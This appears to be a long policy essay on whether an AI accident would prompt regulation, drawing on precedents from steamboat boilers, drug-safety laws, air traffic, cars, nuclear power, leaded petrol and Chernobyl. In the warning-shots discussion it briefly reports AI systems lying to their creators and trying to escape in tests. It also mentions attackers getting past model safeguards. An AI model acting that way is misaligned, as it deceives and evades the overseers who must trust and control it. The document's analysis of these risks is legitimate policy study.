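Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes shows that a prepared group of specialists can draw attention to prevention, but less so when a specific disaster is under discussion. According to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, witnesses before Congress talked mainly about disaster relief when the subject was hurricanes, whether or not they were discussing a particular storm. On earthquakes, they talked mainly about relief when discussing a particular earthquake, but otherwise about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal scheme to limit the damage from future ones. Seismologists and engineers had kept prevention on the agenda between disasters, while hurricanes had no comparable group. After an AI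 accident, the equivalent of disaster relief would be compensating victims and repairing systems, which would not change the next model.

A ready proposal can also be the wrong one. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Iraq. Some American officials wanted to overthrow its government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they used the attacks as their excuse, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. Yudkowsky and Soares find this somewhat encouraging, because prepared politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence in the same way. But AI companies have proposals too, and a government can adopt "buy better AI to defend against bad AI" more easily than a halt.

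In the United States, a legislature that wants to require reporting and audits can copy laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. Proposals for a federal power to keep a dangerous model off the market are less developed. Campaigners could adapt the ban in SB 1047, but Congress would still have to choose an agency, a test and a threshold.

### Passage

Most proposals fail in most years, and a few succeed suddenly. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain this pattern in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that a small group of officials, legislators and companies often controls a policy area, protected by the area's favourable public image. American nuclear power had such an image in the 1950s, when people associated it with progress and cheap electricity. While the image lasts, outsiders leave policy to the experts. Once it worsens,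 other committees, courts and state governments demand a role, and policy that had hardly changed for decades can shift within a few years. Baumgartner and Jones called this punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

Their later work on government budgets gives the idea a statistical form. Compared with a bell curve, far more of the yearly changes in spending are tiny, more are huge, and fewer are moderate. Legislatures can deal with only a few issues at a time, and a new law needs many people's agreement, so pressure can build for years without any effect and then produce a large change at once.

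On this account, policy moves in Lindblom's small steps in ordinary years, and the accident-driven view describes the exceptions. But the theory doesn't require an accident in those exceptional years. An image can also change because of an election, a court case or a gradual shift in how journalists write about a subject.

Passing the law is the step most likely to fail, because opponents need to win only once. They can stop a bill in committee, in either chamber or on the governor's desk, and delay helps them because public interest fades. If no law passes, the courts deal with the accident under existing law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, draws this lesson from the early internet, when prosecutors charged Robert Morris over a self-copying program he released in 1988. California's lawsuit against OpenAI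 is another example. A court case can make developers more careful, but it can also make a new law less likely, because politicians can say that someone is already dealing with the problem.

### Enforcement

Public attention is usually low by the time a rule takes effect, so an agency created under public pressure has to enforce the rule without that pressure. The European Commission, for instance, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models more than five years after it proposed the Act.

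Downs was fairly optimistic about this. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, which was still running successful programmes after the public had lost interest in poverty, though with far less money than the problem required. Congress later replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, although Head Start, a programme for young children that the office had launched, still exists. Supporters of an AI agency would do well to create it quickly and fund it from fees on developers, as New York and Illinois do. Speed matters because American governments have mostly set up and reorganised agencies when public concern was at its peak or just after.

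A new disaster can also undo the response to an old one. According to the profile *Thomas A. Birkland*, he argues in another publication that the government's change of focus after the attacks of September 2001 helped to erode its ability to manage disasters, and that Hurricane Katrina exposed the damage in 2005. An AI safety office could similarly lose its staff if the next emergency were a war or a financial crisis.

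### How often the whole chain holds

The accident-driven route has at least as many steps as the seven-step roadmap, so the same arithmetic applies. If an accident has happened and each of the six remaining steps succeeds 80% of the time (again an invented figure), the chance of an enforced law is 0.8^6, or about 26%.

With three accidents and independent outcomes, the chance that at least one leads to an enforced law is about 60%. But the outcomes are unlikely to be independent. If the first bill fails because a Senate committee is hostile, the second will probably go to the same committee. The committee may have a new chair two years later, which is one reason the spacing of accidents matters as well as their number. Some accidents would also be so severe that nobody could try again.

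### Eight conditions for an AI warning shot

The MIRI researchers set out eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to lead to effective action against superintelligence. They applied these conditions to several kinds of event, including a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help.

| Condition | What it requires | AI-caused pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people know now | Plausible, since AI already helps more people to develop dangerous pathogens |
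| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Doubtful |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | Its effects come fast enough for people to experience a single moment | Yes |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what the audience had thought plausible | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | The audience believes that AI caused it, whether or not this is true | Probably not |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Probably not |
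| Available response | A well-formed policy exists and has well-placed advocates | Left out, because it depends little on the type of event |

A pandemic clearly meets the three conditions in the middle of the table, but attribution is difficult. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from and have not settled the origin of the 1918 influenza. Even if they traced a new virus to a particular laboratory, its genome might not show whether the people there had used AI.

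The best evidence would be the attacker's conversations with a model. Investigators could find them only if the developer had kept them. Companies may keep a conversation for long only if their software flags it as dangerous, and an attacker who got past the safeguards may have escaped the flagging too. The developer would also have to cooperate, although the records would incriminate it. Investigators would then have to connect the conversations to the virus, and a careful attacker could spread them over several accounts and models. A more careful attacker would download an open model and leave no records with any company.

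The other unmet condition is a backlash against AI. AI companies have promised medical breakthroughs for years, and scientists would probably use AI in the search for a vaccine. A government could reasonably conclude that it needed more AI, along with better monitoring of synthetic DNA. For someone mainly worried about pandemics, that would be a good outcome. The MIRI researchers want to halt the development of superintelligence, so their conditions are strict and they count this outcome as a failure. A campaigner who wanted only mandatory incident reporting could succeed with much less backlash.

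Timing is harder to judge. A severe pandemic could keep governments busy for years without slowing AI development much. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists developments that could make it difficult or impossible for governments to restrain AI later: the spread of the necessary hardware, continued progress in algorithms, and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. He adds that it may be impossible to know when the point of no return will come. So after an accident, nobody could be sure it had happened early enough for governments to act.

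An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down a power grid would have different weaknesses. Investigators could more easily tell that AI was used, for example from how fast the attacker wrote code. But films and earlier attacks have made the idea familiar, and developers would answer that the same abilities are essential for defence, as Anthropic did after attackers misused its models in 2025. If a hostile state were responsible, people would direct most of their anger at that state.

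The condition that an event be unexpected seems to conflict with Elmore's advice to prepare the public to recognise a warning. Her own experience suggests that both can be right, because an event can surprise someone who already understands why it would matter. She knew enough linguistics to have a view on what it would mean if a machine learned to converse without anyone programming in the rules of grammar, but she didn't expect to see one soon. When ChatGPT appeared, she left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months.

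### Whether a disaster would stop the research

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives the main argument that a disaster caused by an AI company would lead to severe restrictions. Doubters often point out how little governments did about laboratory safety after COVID-19. lc replies that most people regard a pandemic as a natural event, while an AI disaster would give the public, the press and politicians a company to blame. The better comparison is with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. No deaths were conclusively linked to it, yet on lc's account it led to rules that made new American plants uneconomic. lc expects a response like the one to the attacks of September 2001, with much waste and misdirected effort, but also new agencies and much larger powers.

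The nuclear example is weaker than it looks because the accident at Three Mile Island hurt an industry that was already in decline. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly. Baumgartner and Jones also found that nuclear power had lost its favourable image before the accident. AI companies, by contrast, are growing fast and have plenty of money for lobbying. lc's point about blame is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on what happened to nuclear power.

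Several commenters who replied to lc on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* accepted part of the argument. One agreed that a large disaster would bring strong regulation and international agreements, but thought that small disasters were more likely and would not have that effect. Jackson Wagner expected a disaster to stop the most advanced projects for a while, after which others would start abroad or in secret, so advanced AI would arrive later but with less chance of being safe. Another commenter thought regulation could be surprisingly effective if advanced AI needs specialised chips that only large corporations can afford, but would be much harder to make work if advanced AI runs on an old laptop. This agrees with Barnett's concern about the spread of hardware, and it implies that rules made after an early accident would be more effective than rules made after a late one.

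Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to the confidence of lc's title. He thought a disaster could delay advanced AI or bring it closer, and nobody knows which. The strictest rules would probably come in the countries whose developers are already the most careful, leaving the reckless ones ahead. Frightened politicians would know that something was wrong but not what to do about it, and rules made in a panic are hard to remove later. He also argued that a large random change usually makes things worse, because a good outcome needs many things to go right at once. One possible reply is that an accident isn't random, since it gives specific information about what failed. Another, which Bensinger accepts, is that a gamble looks better if the present course is very bad, but he says that's no reason to expect a sensible reaction.

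### Whether to wait for one

Elmore objects to waiting for an accident, partly because she thinks it callous to hope for deaths that would make her work easier when the purpose of that work is to prevent them. She also thinks waiting doesn't make sense as a strategy, because the public will respond to an accident only as far as campaigners have prepared people for it, and campaigners would have to do the same work if no accident were coming.

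In the best reply to Elmore's post, a reader suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity", which need not involve harm. Someone who expects such windows would still act a little differently from someone who expects steady progress. They would keep finished proposals in reserve, avoid alarming statements that might damage their credibility before a window opens, and spend more time building relationships with officials than pushing for immediate change. Elmore agreed with these suggestions and saw no conflict with her argument. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much effort to put into persuading the public now.

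Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the warnings will ever become clear enough. In *Will there be warning shots?* they recall that around 2010, people argued that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests and drawn little reaction. Each new attempt is only a little more serious than the last, so it seems like old news. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. The accidents that people survive will therefore come from weaker systems, and companies can present a stronger system as the cure.

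They also doubt that AI companies could learn much from an accident. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA's engineers were able to find the probable cause and correct it because they understood their spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly what produced it.

But repeated events sometimes add up. Kingdon thought that a crisis often works only in combination with earlier ones, and Birkland's 2006 book *Lessons of Disaster*, according to the profile *Thomas A. Birkland*, bases its model of learning after disasters on accumulated experience. Which effect occurs probably depends on who is watching. Officials and specialists keep records and can see a trend, while most newspaper readers compare the latest incident with the last one they remember. A series of small accidents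 could therefore persuade a regulator to write stricter rules without producing the public anger that a halt would need.

### A shock that speeds up the race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Americans already knew that the Soviet Union had atomic and hydrogen bombs and had tested an intercontinental missile that August, but most had not been very worried. An American admiral dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the public saw that a larger one might carry nuclear warheads.

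As a warning, Sputnik met nearly all the MIRI conditions. It was sudden, unexpected, frightening and clearly the work of the Soviet Union. A proposal for funding science was also already waiting. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research in the Second World War, had wanted the new National Science Foundation to start with $33.5 million, but Congress gave it $3.5 million in its first full year. Within a year of Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the foundation's budget had tripled. But there was no backlash against rockets, and the United States responded by building more of them.

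Bensinger thinks an AI disaster could have a similar effect by convincing everyone that AI is powerful and deserves far more investment. The MIRI researchers especially expect military demonstrations to do this. If AI-written software let one drone defeat ten others, most generals would want to buy it.

The best reply is that Sputnik was a rival's success, while the accident-driven view is about failures. An accident at an American company gives Congress no reason to believe that China is ahead. A successful Chinese attack using AI would give Congress a reason to believe that, and the United States would probably respond by building AI faster.

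## How past technologies moved from harm to national regulation

People who expect AI rules to follow an accident can cite several American precedents. The first federal safety law came after steamboat explosions, the modern drug laws after a mass poisoning, and the Federal Aviation Agency after a mid-air collision. But most of these laws had supporters in Congress before the accident, and some equally shocking accidents changed very little.

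### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats opened the Mississippi and its tributaries to trade in the early nineteenth century, and their boilers often burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

States acted first. Alabama required inspections in 1826, and five other states passed similar laws over the next decade. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws were almost useless because each applied only to travel within one state.

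Congress considered bills after two deadly steamboat explosions but passed neither. The Aetna exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, and a House bill on high-pressure boilers soon died. The Helen McGregor exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60. An 1832 bill would have paid for federal inspections and banned crews from building up steam in a stopped boat without enough water in the boiler. The ban made sense because most boilers burst at or near a dock. The engine drove the water pump, so when the boat stopped, the boiler could run low and overheat.

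The explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor led the government to pay for research, in what historians consider the first federal grant for science. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent five years on experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. It disproved several popular theories, such as the idea that water in a hot boiler turned into explosive hydrogen.

President Martin Van Buren then asked for a law, and the Senate passed a bill in early 1838. That April the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The House then passed the bill, and it became law on 7 July, less than three months after the Moselle exploded but 14 years after the Aetna did.

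The law was weak. It required inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but set no standard for a safe one. Inspectors' only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Congress relied more on punishment after the fact. A captain could face a manslaughter charge, and a federal court held in *United States v. Farnham* (1853) that prosecutors did not have to prove negligence. In a civil suit, the explosion itself counted as evidence of negligence. But few victims sued, partly because owners seldom had enough money to be worth suing. Steven Shavell described the same problem in general terms almost 150 years later.

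Congress tried again in August 1852. Seven explosions in the previous eight months had killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. That number may be too high, because Langlois and colleagues' data imply about 390 deaths on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 together, though they leave out the east coast. Under the new law, government inspectors licensed engineers and pilots and tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Boats also needed a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it. Many western owners supported the law because the government would pay for the inspections.

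Langlois and colleagues measured the effect of both laws on explosions and deaths per mile travelled, allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and crowding. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. Their estimates for the 1852 law imply about 65% fewer explosions and 83% fewer deaths than the trend alone would have produced. The paper is a first draft and covers only eight years after the 1852 law, so the exact figures are tentative. Travel had been getting safer since the 1820s without effective regulation, as builders and crews learned from experience. The worst explosion came after both laws, in 1865, when the Sultana blew up on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people.

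### The 1937 poisoning

In the early 1930s, a 1906 law allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against mislabelled or adulterated medicines already on sale, but it did not require manufacturers to test new drugs for safety. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) quotes the agency's head, Walter Campbell, as saying that dinitrophenol had killed or blinded many of its users and that cinchophen, taken for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage. Congress had not changed the law in response to either drug.

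A bill to replace the 1906 law had been before Congress since June 1933. David Cavers, a law professor who had helped write the first draft, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Opponents fought the bill on three main points. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing the same product in many places at once. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which policed advertising but could not punish a first offence, did not want to share that job with the FDA. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, wanted the courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on poison residues.

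The bill nearly passed in June 1936. Both chambers had approved versions of it, and only the dispute over advertising remained. The Senate offered a compromise giving the FDA control of advertising that affected health, but the House rejected it 190 to 70. Sam Rayburn, one of the bill's defenders in the House, said that in 23 years he had never seen anyone lobby harder than the members of the FTC.

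In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company had checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for safety. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

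Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the rest. They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons, including a bottle that a family had left on a grave in South Carolina. The FDA could legally seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

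President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known and five years after Senator Copeland of New York introduced the first bill. Manufacturers now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The act also covered cosmetics and medical devices, and gave the FDA clear authority to inspect factories.

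### What the poisoning changed, and what it did not

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, uses this act to examine what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event exposes the harm an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and politicians respond with rules. Carpenter and Sin say this narrative is common among scholars. Its main rival is capture theory, which holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

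*Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, credits the public outcry over the tragedy with reshaping the drug provisions and with having "propelled the bill itself through Congress". The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

The poisoning led directly to the clause on new drugs. In 1933 the drafters had kept to the FDA's existing role of acting after an offence. Cavers thought that a full licensing system would protect consumers far better, but that Congress would never have accepted one. None of the bills before 1937 required approval before sale, so he thought the disaster might well have happened even if one of them had passed. After the deaths, Copeland proposed such a requirement, and the Senate approved it without debate. Congress put it into force immediately, while most of the act took effect a year later.

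It is harder to show that the poisoning got the rest of the bill through. Cavers writes that there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". The obstacle in 1936 had been a dispute over which agency would regulate advertising. The poisoning did not persuade Congress to give that power to the FDA. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress gave it to the FTC in a separate law. The bill's supporters had lost the dispute, but settling it removed the obstacle. The poisoning did not deter the apple growers either. In June the House passed a version that let any of more than 80 district courts block a rule for the whole country. The secretary of agriculture said he would rather keep the old law, and negotiators from the two chambers weakened the provision before the final vote.

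The bill itself also drew little public outcry. Newspapers and radio stations warned people about the poison, but Cavers complains that the press hardly mentioned the legislation, largely because publishers feared losing advertising revenue. In five years, the New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the act passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

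Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), gives officials much of the credit. According to a review in Asterisk by a former FDA employee, he argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress used the deaths to win powers the agency already wanted. Coverage of the poisoning was limited at first, and by his account most victims were black men, whom the press largely ignored. According to another review, Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, the secretary of agriculture then distributed photographs of a six-year-old white girl who had died, and FDA officials argued for a government licensing system.

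Carpenter is convincing about how the story spread, but the officials needed the deaths as well as the campaign to win a licensing system. They had been publicising dangerous products since 1933 with a travelling display that a journalist named the Chamber of Horrors, and it had not been enough.

Both sides of the AI dispute can therefore use the case. A planner can say that the new clause had to be added to a bill, and that a complete one was ready. Someone who expects rules only after accidents can say that the planners had thought the act's strictest provision unattainable.

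### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In 1960, an American company applied under the 1938 act to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries were prescribing to pregnant women. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, found the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve the drug, a power she would not have had under the 1906 law. Thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States, but a few American children were harmed because the company had given samples to doctors.

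Senator Estes Kefauver was already trying to change the drug laws. He had started hearings in 1959, mainly about high prices, and introduced a bill in April 1961, but by the summer of 1962 it was in trouble. His subcommittee then leaked Kelsey's story to the Washington Post, which published it in July. Carpenter, quoted in Asterisk, calls the article "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation". President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments in October, about three months after the article and 18 months after Kefauver introduced his bill.

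The new law fitted the accident poorly. Its most important new rule required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked, but thalidomide's problem was that it was dangerous, and the FDA could already reject dangerous drugs. Other parts of the law, such as FDA control over trials on patients, were more relevant. Kefauver's proposals to lower prices by limiting drug patents failed because the birth defects gave legislators no reason to vote for them.

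Under the rule on effectiveness, the FDA removed many useless drugs from the market and made randomised trials the normal way to test a new one. Critics complained for decades that the rule also delayed good drugs, which reached Europe first. The former employee who reviewed Carpenter's book thinks the complaint had some merit but the delay has since disappeared.

### Air traffic

By the mid-1950s, American airliners shared the sky with fast military jets, and outside controlled airspace pilots avoided each other mainly by looking out of the window. The Civil Aeronautics Administration ran air traffic control with little radar, and a separate board wrote the safety rules. In February 1956, President Eisenhower appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to plan a new system.

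On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Congress voted more money for radar and controllers, and in 1957 it created a temporary board to modernise the airways. Curtis recommended a single independent agency that year, but nobody hurried to set it up. In April and May 1958, military jets hit two more airliners, killing about 60 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill to create the agency the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower signed it in August.

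The Federal Aviation Act created the Federal Aviation Agency and gave it the power to write safety rules and to control civil and military traffic together. The Act came 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision but only three months after the most recent collision. Citing only the Grand Canyon accident therefore makes Congress seem slower to act than it was and overstates that accident's influence on the law.

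Collisions continued after the agency was created. In December 1960 two airliners collided over New York, killing 134 people, more than had died in the Grand Canyon collision. Flying has become far safer since, but jet engines, better radar and collision warnings all contributed, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from the 1958 act.

### Cars

Cars killed far more Americans than all these accidents together, and no single crash led to a national law. By 1966 about 50,000 people were dying on the roads every year. States licensed drivers and set speed limits. A House subcommittee began studying traffic safety in 1956, and a 1964 law set safety standards for cars the federal government bought. Otherwise, manufacturers could design cars much as they liked.

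Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, argued that manufacturers knew how to make cars safer and chose not to. General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's life, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. In September, the book and the scandal led to the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the government set safety standards for every new car. The first standards applied from January 1968.

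Carpenter and Sin include Nader's work among the "critical events" of the tragedy narrative, along with Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which helped to pass the 1906 food and drug law. Including books is reasonable in a theory about public attention, but the claim that rules need an accident means little if a book counts as one. The car law is better evidence that campaigners can draw attention to a harm that everybody is used to.

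In National Safety Council figures reproduced by Langlois and colleagues, the death rate fell from about 18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the mid-1920s to 6.0 in 1957 and 5.5 in 1967, before many cars met the new standards. By 1977 it was 3.4. The rate fell by 8% in the decade before the standards and by 39% in the decade after, though the national speed limit of 1974 explains part of the second drop. The much larger fall before 1957 happened without federal rules on car design, as it had with boilers before 1852.

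### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 did almost no measurable harm to health, but about 140,000 people left the area, according to The Option Space's essay on warning shots. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a very similar accident and its cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could already license reactors, order changes and shut plants down, so Congress did not need to pass a major new law. After an inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny reported in October 1979, the NRC tightened its requirements for operator training, control-room design and emergency plans. It finished its new emergency planning rule in August 1980, 17 months after the accident. The inquiry also recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single head, but this did not happen.

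The power companies moved faster than the government. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect every American nuclear plant and compare it with the rest. INPO shares the results with the companies' chief executives but not with the public. Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that companies accept this because, after Three Mile Island, each believed that one more accident at anybody's plant could end the whole industry.

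INPO's peer inspections seem to have worked best when backed by a regulator that could shut down a plant. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little success. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and closed the plant. INPO's criticism helped to force out the company's leaders only after the closure.

Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, and no American power reactor has melted down since. There have been near misses, including corrosion that ate almost all the way through a reactor's lid in Ohio before anyone found it in 2002.

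The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is an attractive model for AI because AI developers, like nuclear power companies, suffer when another company has an accident. But American power companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and could share what they learned without losing customers. AI developers are less likely to show their competitors how their systems fail, which is one reason to prefer outside evaluators such as METR to inspection by rivals.

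### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol stayed on sale for 70 years despite an early accident, a pause in sales and an expert inquiry. General Motors and Standard Oil began to sell it in 1923, because a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, but there were no federal rules on what companies put in fuel.

In October 1924, five workers making an additive for leaded gasoline at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after hallucinations and convulsions. Workers had died at other plants too. New York City and several other places banned leaded gasoline, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales while the U.S. Surgeon General held an inquiry.

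The US Surgeon General's committee had about seven months to study leaded petrol. It compared drivers and garage workers exposed to the fuel with others who were not, and found no good reason for a ban. It recommended safety rules for people who made and handled the additive. It also warned that wider use might create dangers it had not been able to study, and asked the government to continue the research. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next four decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

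The government issued its first limits on lead in petrol in December 1973, 49 years after the deaths in New Jersey. It acted partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet other pollution rules. A complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

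The accident led to precautions against acute poisoning in factories, the kind of harm it had revealed, but not against the slow poisoning of everyone else. The inquiry may have made the slow poisoning worse, because it let companies say for decades that experts had looked into the matter.

### Accidents without laws, and laws without accidents

An accident preceded nearly every famous safety law. But a list of these laws is weak evidence of what happens after an accident, because it leaves out every accident that led to no law. It also tends to leave out laws passed without an accident, since they are less memorable.

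Langlois and colleagues' data imply about 240 steamboat boiler explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1852. Both federal steamboat laws of the period followed explosions, but that is fewer than one law for every hundred explosions. Because at least one explosion happened every year, a law passed in any year would have come soon after one.

A fairer test would choose accidents by size, before anyone looked at the political results, and count how many were followed by a law within, say, two years. It would then compare that with how often laws were passed in similar periods without a large accident. If laws were no more common after accidents, the accidents probably didn't cause them.

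The Option Space partly avoids the problem by including cases with different outcomes, some of which led to little international cooperation. But it chose well-documented cases that often come up in debates about AI, which excluded forgotten accidents. The cases in this section have the same weakness. Leaded petrol is the only one in which the government investigated an accident and then let the product continue almost unchanged, and there must be many more like it that nobody remembers.

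Accidents that don't quickly lead to a law can still matter later. The accidents on the Aetna and the Helen McGregor brought boiler safety to lawmakers' attention, and the second led to funding for scientific research. Counting only laws passed within two years of an accident would miss these effects. But the longer the period counted, the easier it becomes to attribute any law to some accident.

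### What the cases can show about AI

The drug act is the most useful precedent for a power to keep dangerous AI models off the market, which American states have failed to pass. It shows that an accident can lead to a law requiring approval before sale, even after the drafters had given up on that requirement. But sulfanilamide was an unusually easy case. One product from one company had killed people, chemists identified the poison within days, and a simple animal test would have detected it.

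These advantages may all be missing after an AI accident. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of what OpenAI's models could do, so a rule requiring tests before release, as the 1938 act did, would not have prevented it. A useful rule would have to cover how companies run the tests. There is also no cheap test yet, equivalent to feeding the mixture to a rat, that reliably separates safe models from dangerous ones.

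The first law after an accident may be a poor one. The 1838 steamboat law set no standard for a safe boiler, and Congress took 14 years to correct this. The rules written in 1852 still fitted the boats of 1860 despite the delay, because the basic design of the western steamboat engine was settled by the end of the 1830s. An AI law that took 14 years to correct would apply to systems its drafters had never imagined.

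Anyone who has followed SB 53 would also recognize the opponents of the food and drug bill. According to Cavers, they wanted a law narrow enough to leave their business alone but good enough to convince the public that Congress had dealt with the problem. The weak boiler law of 1838 suggests that such a law can last a long time, although a stronger one eventually followed it.

These cases cannot be used to estimate how likely an AI accident is to lead to a good law, because of how people choose them. They also come from one country and from technologies whose failures did limited damage. Americans learned about boilers from hundreds of explosions, each of which left the rest of the country unharmed and able to respond. A serious AI accident might harm the rest of the country too, or leave it unable to respond.

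### How long each law took

Every statute in the table except the air traffic law came within eight months of the accident usually credited for it. In each of these cases, members of Congress had already worked on a bill or held hearings on the subject. The same laws took between 18 months and 28 years when measured from the first national bill or inquiry. The short lags after accidents are therefore poor evidence of how fast Congress could write a law on a subject it had never studied.

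| Case | Event that gets the credit | Law or rule | Time since the event | Time since the first national bill or inquiry | What happened to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, first law | Moselle explosion, April 1838 | July 1838 | Under 3 months | 14 years | No measurable change |
| Steamboats, second law | Series of explosions, 1851–52 | August 1852 | Up to 8 months | 28 years | About 65% fewer explosions than expected |
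| Drug safety | Sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | June 1938 | 8 months | 5 years | FDA could keep thalidomide off general sale |
| Drug effectiveness | Article on thalidomide, July 1962 | October 1962 | 3 months | 18 months from the bill, nearly 3 years from the hearings | FDA removed many useless drugs |
| Air traffic | Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | August 1958 | 26 months | 2½ years | Long-term fall, but a worse collision in 1960 |
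| Cars | General Motors scandal, March 1966 | September 1966 | 6 months | 10 years | Death rate down 39% from 1967 to 1977 |
| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979; emergency-planning rule, August 1980 | 9 months; 17 months | NRC used existing powers | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, no further meltdown |
| Leaded petrol | Workers' deaths, October 1924 | First limits, December 1973; full ban, 1996 | 49 years; 71 years | 48 years; 70 years | Blood lead down by more than three-quarters |

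## International agreements after disasters, and rules made before any harm

The American laws on boilers, drugs and aircraft needed only one government to act. But companies in two rival countries, the United States and China, lead the development of frontier AI, and a law that one country passed after an accident would not bind the other's developers. The American cases also provide little evidence about whether states or scientists ever accept limits before anyone is harmed.

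### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation and Sweden pressed Moscow for an explanation. On 26 September, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, adopted two binding conventions. One requires a country to warn promptly of an accident that may send radiation across a border. The other sets up a system for requesting and offering help.

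According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the agency's board asked for the two texts on 21 May, and experts from 62 countries wrote them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. The experts could draw on model assistance agreements that the agency had circulated in 1967, as Watanabe recounts in *Multilateral conventions*, and on guidelines it had published on emergency help in 1984 and cross-border warnings in 1985.

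Before Chernobyl, this drafting had produced very little. Some European neighbours had signed bilateral agreements, but the IAEA (1986) acknowledged that its only assistance agreement with its members dated from 1963 and covered four Nordic countries. The accident finally made governments want a treaty, and the experts needed less than four weeks because they had the guidelines to work from.

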